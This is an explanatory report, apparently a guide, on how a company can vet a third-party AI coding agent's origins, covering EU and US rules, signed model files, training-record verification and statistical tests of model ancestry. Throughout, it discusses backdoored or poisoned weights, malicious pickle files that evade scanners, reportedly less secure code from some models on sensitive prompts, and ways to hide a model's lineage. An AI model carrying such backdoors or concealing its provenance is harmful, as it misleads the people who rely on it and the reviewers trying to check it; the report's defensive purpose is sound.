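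Undeclared distillation could affect a buyer in two ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, and such sanctions might disrupt products built on those companies' models. The agencies also advise American developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make the copying less useful. If developers do this, a model trained on the altered answers could learn flaws that nobody else in its supply chain knows about, and pass them on to products built on it.

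The hypothetical vendor can guarantee that it has declared its own teacher models. It probably can't guarantee that the base model's developer has done so, and "unknown" would be a more credible entry than "none" for that developer's teacher models.

### Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the models into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a question about whether the provider trained on data from other AI models, and which ones. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that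 were on the market before August 2025.

Under these duties, the provider must inform the vendor that builds the product, but not the vendor's customers, so the company considering the coding agent can't demand the documents. The Act also exempts many open-weight models with a free and open-source licence from both the technical documentation and the duty to inform product builders, except for the most powerful models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. A vendor that builds on open weights may therefore have little documentation to pass on.

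A company that modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the base model accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to Cursor's figures, Cursor used three times as much as the original training, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU and would have to document its own changes.

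The hypothetical vendor's fine-tuning would probably use a tiny fraction of the original compute, so these rules wouldn't apply to the vendor. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of security risk because planting a backdoor takes very little training.

### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no general requirement of this kind. Its most detailed proposals come from a report that the chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The committees examined where Chinese open-weight models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the Select Committee's press release for the report, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the report's foreword, the chairmen warn that a company can download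 a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Purchasing records won't reveal such a model, because downloading it can cost nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including one behind an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Yet both Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash reported spending at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A company can make such an estimate only if it knows where it uses each model, which is a good reason to keep an inventory whatever one thinks of Chinese models.

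The committees make 12 recommendations, some under the heading "Know What Is Running". Among the recommendations, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for declaring where models come from and an AI bill of materials. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would bar the models from federal systems too, with a narrow process for waivers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The recommendations were two weeks old in early December 2026, and companies have no duty to follow them unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

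The Trump administration was considering a narrower measure that month. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, and no public decision seems to have followed by early December. The plan, as Reuters describes it, would not require a full lineage, but it might still help buyers indirectly, since a company can't disclose that a purchased agent has a Chinese base model unless the vendor tells the company.

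Members of Congress have also advanced narrower bills. One would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Another, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported unanimously in April, would set up a process to identify foreign actors that extract key features of American models. Neither bill appears to give customers the right to a declaration of a model's ancestry.

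### Whether the country of origin matters

The House chairmen treat Chinese origin as a risk in itself. They argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They also fear dependence, and point to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The evidence most relevant to a coding agent comes from independent researchers the committees cite. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The code is less secure whether this is deliberate or an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics.

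Companies that use Chinese models emphasize what happens after the download. Airbnb says its Chinese models run only through approved US-based service providers, which keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" its Qwen model for safety, accuracy and neutrality and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. Robinson said Composer 2's test results differ from Kimi K2.5's because of Cursor's additional training. Open weights also let a customer run tests that aren't possible with a closed American model.

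Avoiding Chinese models also has drawbacks. The committees themselves found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese models, and that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

Separating the risks resolves some of the disagreement. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk that user data will be sent to China. Dependence is a real but slower problem, because a company can keep using weights it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

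Hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to resolve. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. He is right about hidden behaviour, because moving a model to another server does not change what it has learned. If a model's test results differ after retraining, the model has changed, but a backdoor could still be there. Being able to inspect the weights helps with this problem only if someone can find a backdoor that way.

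Knowing the model's country is useful, but it isn't enough to decide whether to trust the model. Composer 2 had an American brand but was built on a Chinese base model. If the September advisory is right, several Chinese models were distilled from American ones. An intruder could also tamper with an American developer's weights. A company that supplies federal agencies may want to avoid a Kimi-based agent, because the committees' proposed bar could force it to replace the agent. A company without such customers could reasonably accept the agent and test it more thoroughly. Either company would need to run the same checks on an American base model's files and training records.

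## Checking signatures on weights and training records

The company has a copy of the weights and the vendor's declaration, which contains file hashes and a training history. Digital signatures let the company check, with little effort, that its copy consists of the files the vendor declared. It is much harder to prove the training history with evidence other than the vendor's word, and the methods for doing so are mostly research prototypes.

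### How a publisher signs a model

Changing one character in a file gives it a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under SHA-256, the usual method. A publisher who signs a hash therefore vouches for one exact file. But a model is a folder of files: the weights, often in several pieces, plus a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing the whole folder at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that comes down to four steps:

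1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

If a publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine genuine files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. For example, the attacker could pair new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still be valid. The publisher can prevent this by signing a single manifest that covers all the files in a release.

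The publisher also has to protect the private key, because anyone who steals it can sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by making keys disposable. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. The program signs the manifest and deletes the key. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public list where nobody can alter old entries unnoticed.

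According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signing log helps a company monitor signing events, so that a rogue employee can't quietly release a model under the company's name. This works only if somebody at the company reads the log. Publishers can also sign with ordinary long-lived keys and certificates, but those signatures don't need a log entry.

### Verifying the company's copy

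The reviewer first needs to know whose signature to expect. The vendor should state this in the contract, either as a public key or as a named account. The verification program then does the following:

1. It checks that the certificate or key belongs to the expected signer and, with Sigstore, that the log contains the signing event.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It computes a fresh hash of each file on the company's disk.
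4. It compares these hashes with the manifest, and accepts the model only if all of them match.

Suppose someone with access to the download server has added a hidden instruction to the chat template. The comparison would look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the company's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e... | 7c1e... |
| Weights, part 2 | b05a... | b05a... |
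| Tokenizer | e94d... | e94d... |
| Chat template | 30f8... | c6b2... |

Deleting only the configuration file after signing a model makes verification fail for the whole model, even though the weights are intact. When Red Hat tried this with a small IBM model, the verification program reported a signature mismatch.

The attacker could edit the manifest to show the new hash, but then the original signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the edited manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the reviewer must check that it comes from the expected signer. An old release's signature also stays valid, so the reviewer should compare the hashes with those in the vendor's declaration to avoid accepting a version with known flaws.

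In an early benchmark from Sigstore, signing a 14-gigabyte model took 2.1 seconds and verifying it took 1.8, so the company can verify the files more than once without much delay. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading the model. It also advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the model before its release.

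### Signed models can still be harmful

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are safe. A vendor could train a backdoor into a model, deliberately or by using poisoned data, and sign it like any other. Ordinary software has had this problem too. Attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code into its updates before the company signed them, so customers received malware with a genuine signature.

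The signature is still useful after something goes wrong, because the vendor can't plausibly deny having released those exact files. CoSAI's approach builds on this by having publishers make signed claims and customers decide whose to believe. A publisher who makes a false claim loses customers' trust.

Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code, which runs on the customer's machine before the model produces any output. The main risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights in a format based on pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default loaded only a limited set of data types.

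Scanners such as Picklescan and ModelScan read a pickle file's instructions without running them and look for calls to dangerous functions. Attackers can evade these scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for open models. The attackers had deliberately broken the files partway through, and Picklescan failed to flag them. Python carries out the instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before Python reached the broken part.

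Avoiding pickle altogether is safer. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only the numbers and a short description of their layout, so loading a file runs no code from it. Safetensors became the default format in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A company can ban pickle files, which CoSAI gives as an example of a sensible policy. Some models come with their own Python programs, which a reviewer should read like any other outside code.

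None of this protects against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of numbers that safetensors stores like any others.

### Which publishers sign their models

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC is the first major model site to offer this. Customers verify a model with NVIDIA's public certificate, but NVIDIA's instructions have them get the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so a careful customer would confirm the certificate through another channel.

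OpenSSF lists Kaggle, Google's model site, among the sites that have integrated the format, but describes the features as a prototype. Hugging Face has a different mechanism that lets users sign each change they upload. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) relied on the website's own "verified" label because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys at the time. Such a label gives no protection if someone breaks into the website.

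The fictional vendor's base model may therefore have no signature. In that case the vendor can compare its files with hashes the developer has published elsewhere, or ask the developer to confirm them. If the base model does have a signature, the vendor should have verified it before fine-tuning. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says that one time to check a model is when it is used as the input to another model.

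### From signed files to signed build records

Software companies have begun to sign records of how they made a program as well as the program itself, often in a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which makes a claim about that file. OpenSSF's signatures already use this format, and the claim can be almost anything. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub contributor ralphbean lists three claims that suit a model: the signature on its files, a record of how it was built, and a bill of materials.

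All of these statements can refer to the same root hash, a single hash computed from the whole manifest. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the same contributor, follows a model from its developer to Hugging Face and then to a corporate user, with statements attached through that hash. The company could add its own statement after testing the model, without changing the vendor's files.

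A build record is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades this. Its levels were written for compiling software, but they translate to fine-tuning fairly well:

| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for the vendor's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record says how the software was built | The vendor names the base model, data and training code |
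| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The training platform signs the record, not an engineer |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | The training job cannot forge its own record |

Level 3 would stop a dishonest engineer from inventing a training history. It wouldn't stop a dishonest vendor that runs the training platform itself, because the vendor controls the signing key. The company gets more assurance if an independent cloud provider runs the platform and signs the records.

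CoSAI describes three stages of maturity for model signing. At the first, the publisher signs the finished files as a sealed package. At the second, signatures link each model to the models and data it came from. At the third, the publisher adds structured claims about development, testing and compliance, which software can check before allowing a model to run.

The vendor reaches the first stage by signing its checkpoint. To reach the second, it needs a signed record containing the base model's hash, which should match a manifest signed by the base model's developer. If the developer never signed anything, the chain of signatures ends with the vendor's record. CoSAI expects such gaps to be common and recommends keeping whatever partial verification is possible.

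The chain should also cover the step from the 16-bit weights that the company examines to the 8-bit weights on the vendor's servers. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a signed record of this conversion, containing the hashes of both versions, the conversion tool and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors might reveal tampering, but error sizes wouldn't reveal an attack in which someone prepared the 16-bit weights so that normal rounding brings out harmful behaviour. The proposal is a single-author draft and hasn't been adopted as a standard. For the coding agent, the company could simply repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings and check whether it gets the same 8-bit files.

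### Linking an agent's card to its build

Red Hat has applied build records to Agent Cards, which describe agents to one another. The runtime checks described earlier can confirm that a card comes from the program presenting it, but not whether someone altered the card between the developer and the server. An attacker who altered the card could redirect requests or add malicious tool definitions.

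Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a way to close this gap. The developer's automated build system signs each card it produces using a short-lived Sigstore certificate, which records the source-code repository, the exact version of the code and the build procedure. The customer's control program, Rossoctl, then checks the signature, looks for the entry in the public log and confirms that the card came from the expected repository. SPIRE, the identity software introduced earlier, separately identifies the running program.

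The design has large gaps. Rossoctl rejects a card with a bad signature but accepts one with no signature, even when enforcement is on. Red Hat chose this so customers could adopt signing gradually, but an attacker who can replace a card could also strip its signature and pass this check. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent has the skills it advertises, as Red Hat acknowledges.

A more serious limitation for vetting is that the record describes how the card was built, and the card need not mention any weights. A vendor could add the model's root hash to the card, but that wouldn't prove that the server uses that checkpoint. The work is open source, but Red Hat does not offer it as a supported product. Red Hat also mentions an experimental SPIRE feature that refuses to identify any program whose container image lacks a signature.

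### Training logs and replays

A vendor might state in a build record that it fine-tuned Example-Base 3.0 on 200,000 bug fixes. To show that it did, the vendor needs evidence from the training itself.

The simplest evidence is a log that resists later editing. The design in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) records the documents used in each training step, some test results, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights afterwards. It then links the entries:

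`h(t) = SHA-256( h(t−1) + entry(t) )`

Each value in the chain depends on the one before, so changing an early entry changes every later value. An auditor checks that the document list matches the declared dataset, recomputes the chain, compares the first and last weights with the declared models, and looks for inconsistencies in the test results. These checks detect changes a vendor makes to its log afterwards, but not false entries it wrote during training, because a chain computed from false entries is still valid.

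Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, tests whether the entries in a training record are true. The trainer saves the model's weights at intermediate points. An auditor picks some of the steps, repeats them on the recorded data and compares the results. Graphics processors introduce small random differences, so the auditor has to accept results that are close but not identical, which attackers can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents attacks that always produce a false history that passes the original check. Such forgeries can require little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

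Another test relies on the fact that a neural network memorizes the data it has just seen unusually well, an effect that then fades. In the experiments in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), memorization of a batch was usually strongest at the checkpoint saved right after training on it. An auditor can look for this pattern to check whether the trainer skipped some of the declared data. But someone planting a backdoor would more likely add data than skip it, and Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the test does not reliably detect additions.

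Liu and Sharma's system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with hashes of the data and the optimizer's internal state. It also repeats a random sample of steps during training, 1% of them in the main experiments. An extra step would break the sequence of fingerprints, and repeating a recorded step could expose undeclared data used in it. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the system detected data tampering with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

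Checking at the 1% rate can miss a small attack. If each altered step has an independent 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of catching at least one of *k* altered steps is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 95% for 300 altered steps but less than 10% for ten. A company worried about a brief, targeted change should ask for a higher rate.

The practical version also has to run on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect its signing program by scrambling the code, and they assume that the trainer can't extract or imitate it. That is a strong assumption, because the vendor controls the machine and has time to study the program. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hardware protection instead. The vendor fine-tunes at full speed on ordinary equipment and records commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that it can't change later. The customer then selects parts of the training,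 and a trusted execution environment repeats them. The customer receives only the verdict, so the vendor's weights stay secret.

### Mathematical proofs and protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of each training step would let the company check the training without trusting the vendor's computers, while keeping the weights and data secret. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced such proofs for a popular form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on adapters. Each proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of the corrections and the resulting update.

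Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by proving only the model's test score. The trainer first commits to a finished checkpoint. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves what the checkpoint scored. This proof can verify a claim about performance, but it doesn't show how the model reached that score. A backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

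The vendor could also run the whole fine-tuning job inside a trusted execution environment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that this is often impractical on protected processors alone, because large models need graphics processors. Newer graphics processors have their own protection, and in *PAL\*M* (2026), Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues combined one with a protected Intel machine to fine-tune three models on about 52,000 examples. The hardware signed a report containing the hashes of the original model, the data, the settings and the finished model. The training data stayed on an unprotected disk, so the software hashed each record together with its position as it read the data. Swapping or reordering records would change the data's hash.

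The reported costs differ enormously:

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and 1% replay, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Proof of each training step, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step on one example, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Proof of a test result, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations, plus a one-time commitment to the weights |
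| Fine-tuning in protected hardware, Chantasantitam and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 2.27% more time than on the same protected machine without the measurements |

At Liao and colleagues' rates, a single graphics processor would take between 21 months and five years to prove one pass over the vendor's 200,000 bug fixes, one example at a time. Many processors could share the work, but few vendors would pay for it. Checking each proof takes less than four seconds.

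Protected hardware is far more practical, though the 2.27% doesn't include any slowdown from the protection itself. The experiments used one graphics processor, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks matters here because a vendor that trains on its own premises has physical access to the machine. Renting protected machines from an independent cloud provider would reduce that risk.

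Even a perfect proof shows only that the vendor ran the declared procedure on the declared data. If the 200,000 bug fixes include examples that teach the model to insert a flaw, the proof will still be valid, so somebody has to inspect the data as well.

The vendor's fine-tuning run is short enough that the company can ask for more than a signed statement. The vendor could repeat the run in protected hardware and deliver the resulting checkpoint with the hardware's report. Or an independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could repeat every step from saved checkpoints for roughly the cost of the original run. Either option would give the company good evidence of what happened after the vendor loaded the base model, but would not show what the base model's developer did before that.

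## Testing whether the declared ancestry is true

The vendor says that its model descends from Example-Base 3.0, but the chain of signed records behind that claim may be incomplete. A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. It works on the finished models, so it doesn't need the records.

### Why descendants resemble their parents

A developer who trains a model from scratch begins with random weights. These starting values leave traces that last through training, partly because chance determines which unit in the network learns which function. Two developers who used the same design and data but different random numbers might get models that answer alike, but almost all the weights would differ. *SeedPrints*, a method that uses these traces, can distinguish models by their random start.

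Fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights and usually changes them very little. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare weights, is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.9998 between Meta's Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes, a community fine-tune of it. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

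A descendant inherits its ancestor's weights and habits, such as how it continues an ambiguous sentence and which exam questions it gets wrong. Reviewers who have both models' files can test ancestry by comparing the weights, while those who can only send questions to the suspect model have to compare answers. Comparing weights is more reliable, because separately trained models can give similar answers but practically never have similar weights.

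### Comparing answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs nothing but the models' replies. It goes as follows:

1. The tester collects unfinished sentences of five to twenty words that could continue in many ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". A famous quotation would be useless, because nearly every model completes it in the same way.
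2. The tester sends each sentence to the suspect model and the supposed parent, and records only the first token of each reply.
3. The tester calculates the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
4. The tester does the same with several control models, which serve a similar purpose to the parent but cannot be ancestors of the suspect.
5. For each control, a z-test checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with the control.
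6. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the test reports descent only if the parent beats every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, pairs of pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters agreed on 33% of prompts on average. The medium and large versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64%, although neither descends from the other.

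Here is an illustrative calculation with invented figures. Over 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 20% and with the closest control on 12%. If the two true rates were equal, the best estimate of that rate would be the average, 16%. The standard error of the difference, which is the amount it would typically vary by chance, is then:

`√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.0164`

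The z value expresses the observed difference in standard errors:

`z = (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.0164 ≈ 4.9`

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in two million tries. The formula treats the two percentages as independent, although both come from the same prompts. A calculation that accounts for the shared prompts still gives a z of about 4.5 in the worst case.

Comparing against ten controls makes a misleading result by chance more likely than comparing against one. The Holm-Bonferroni correction accounts for this by sorting the ten p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing such gaps by chance, and comparing the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control has the largest p-value, about 0.0000005. This is below even the strictest limit of 0.005, so the supposed parent passes all ten comparisons.

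This result shows that the suspect answers more like the supposed parent than like any of the controls, and that a lucky choice of prompts doesn't explain it. Descent is the most likely reason, but the two models could also share a base model or have had very similar training data. The result also doesn't show which model came first. The 5% limit on errors accounts for luck in the choice of prompts, but not for a poor choice of controls.

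Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts and no parent named in advance, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. When the tester named the suspected parent, nearly all reported matches were correct, and the test found about the same share of true relationships.

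Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in another that included many specialized ones. A reviewer who tests a coding agent should therefore use other coding models as controls, because with general models as controls, the ordinary similarity between any two coding models could look like descent.

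Sending more prompts found more true relationships but also produced more false matches. In the illustrative example, agreement rates of 20% and 18% would give a z-score of only 1.1 with 1,000 prompts, but 3.6 with 10,000. With enough prompts, a small difference becomes statistically significant even if it comes from similar training data. Choosing prompts on which known models tend to disagree works better. Nikolić and colleagues used this method to cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 without losing accuracy.

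### Looking for shared mistakes

Agreement on the next token depends heavily on how the prompt is formatted. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) re-tested the agreement rate used in the 2025 method and reports its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but fell to 0.556 when chat models received prompts through their own chat templates, as they normally would. The full 2025 test also uses control models, which *Stemma* left out, so it may do somewhat better than this.

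Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions, so the exact wording of a reply doesn't matter. It is similar to how a teacher detects copying, where two pupils who share many unusual wrong answers are more suspicious than two who share right ones. The tester gives the supposed parent 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam covering many subjects, and asks each one with the answer options in four different orders. Questions qualify if the parent keeps choosing the same wrong option and an unrelated model seldom does. The tester keeps the best 40 of these, favouring those on which the parent is most confident.

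The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the parent's mistakes. The tester needs the parent's internal scores for the answer options, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model, but needs only text from the suspect. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model kept 39 of its parent's 40 choices, while an unrelated Qwen model matched only 10.

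Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and its AUC was 0.967. With 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly matched, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs, while the next-token agreement rate found 19.4%. Stemma also worked well when system prompts or sampling settings were changed or documents were added, finding 93.5% of related pairs in a separate set of 1,260.

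The main benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false-positive rate means only six errors, and the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues also counted siblings as related, so a match could mean only that both models descend from a common base.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each query slightly and compares how the two models' responses change. It beat earlier training-free methods on a benchmark called LeaFBench.

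### Comparing weights

A layer of a neural network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Renumbering them wouldn't change the model's outputs, as long as their connections moved with them. Nothing makes separate training runs put similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this difference. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering.

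If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value without control models, provided that at least one of the two models was trained in a standard way. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same Llama design, and all 69 related pairs had p-values of practically zero. The test also correctly treated two models as independent when they had the same design and training data but different random starts. Comparing answers is most likely to mislead in this case.

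Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, instead multiply the weights leading out of a group of units by the weights leading into it. Renumbering the units, which corresponds to multiplying by a permutation matrix P, cancels out:

`(W_out × Pᵀ) × (P × W_in) = W_out × W_in`

They then subtract a component that all trained models of this type share, and compare what remains. A score near 1 indicates common ancestry and a score near 0 indicates none. Their results for Llama 2 show the difference between light and heavy further training:

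| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuned from it | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuned from it | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Extensively trained further on code | 0.336 |
| Seven models of the same design | Trained separately | 0.0004 or less |

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another leading weight-based method. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, the method perfectly separated related from unrelated models across 150 pairs, including models further trained on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, and took less than 30 seconds.

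The main results compare as follows. The tests used different models, so the figures are not a ranking.

| Test | What the tester needs | Relationships found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues, 3,000 prompts | Replies from all models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Stemma | Replies from the suspect, scores from the parent | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 69 of 69 | Equal to the p-value limit the tester chooses |
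| Thakur and Khoury, small GPT-2 models | Both sets of weights | 21 of 21 | 0 of 24 |
| modelDNA | Samples of both sets of weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |

Some weight comparisons are much less decisive. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the resulting curves between models. An anonymous group used this method to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because their curves had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the correlation for days before anyone compared it with those for unrelated pairs, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Even with that baseline, a curve with one point per layer provides far less evidence than thousands of matched units.

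### What can confuse the tests

Heavy further training weakens every kind of test, though tests that compare weights can still work after a lot of it. Zhu and colleagues found a clear match between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model, even after 750 billion tokens of additional training. The vendor's 200,000 bug fixes would amount to far fewer tokens. Tests that compare answers fail more easily, because training can change a model's behaviour a lot while changing its weights little.

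Merging causes a different problem, because a test can correctly confirm the declared parent without revealing the others. Bin Adil and Aamir's software can estimate how much each parent contributed. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published merge weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it can only assign weight to candidates the tester lists. When another model's true parent was missing from the list, the software assigned much of the weight to a grandparent.

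A distilled student model that starts from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, the same as unrelated models. But the student imitates its teacher's answers, so a black-box test might misclassify it as a descendant. Stemma's benchmark doesn't show how often this happens, because its "distilled" models started from the parent's weights. Reviewers still have to rely mainly on the vendor's declaration to learn about teacher models.

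Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. In an experiment described in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), a true descendant and a model from a different base received the same further training. The results of earlier fingerprinting methods largely reflected similarity in training data instead of ancestry. This can be a problem in practice because supposedly independent models may share much of their training text, as *TokenPrint* (2026) points out.

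The similarity score used to test ancestry can be misleading. *REEF* (2024) uses a score called CKA to compare two models' internal activity on the same inputs, because early tests that compared weights failed when someone rearranged or pruned them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that unrelated data can reach a CKA of 0.976 with 200 inputs, the number REEF uses, and 8,192 internal values per input. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias, so a reviewer should ask which version a testing tool uses.

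Rearranging a model's weights is an easy way to hide its ancestry, because it doesn't affect performance. It defeats Zhu and colleagues' basic test and reduces the plain cosine similarity between a model and its parent by more than 93%, but it doesn't change Thakur and Khoury's score. Zhu and colleagues also have a more robust test, which relies on many layers containing two sets of weights that must be reordered together. It matches the two models' units once using each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. The test still found Vicuna's relationship to its parent after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. It also works between models of different sizes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the basic test, it doesn't give mathematically exact p-values, although they behaved correctly on 141 independent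 pairs.

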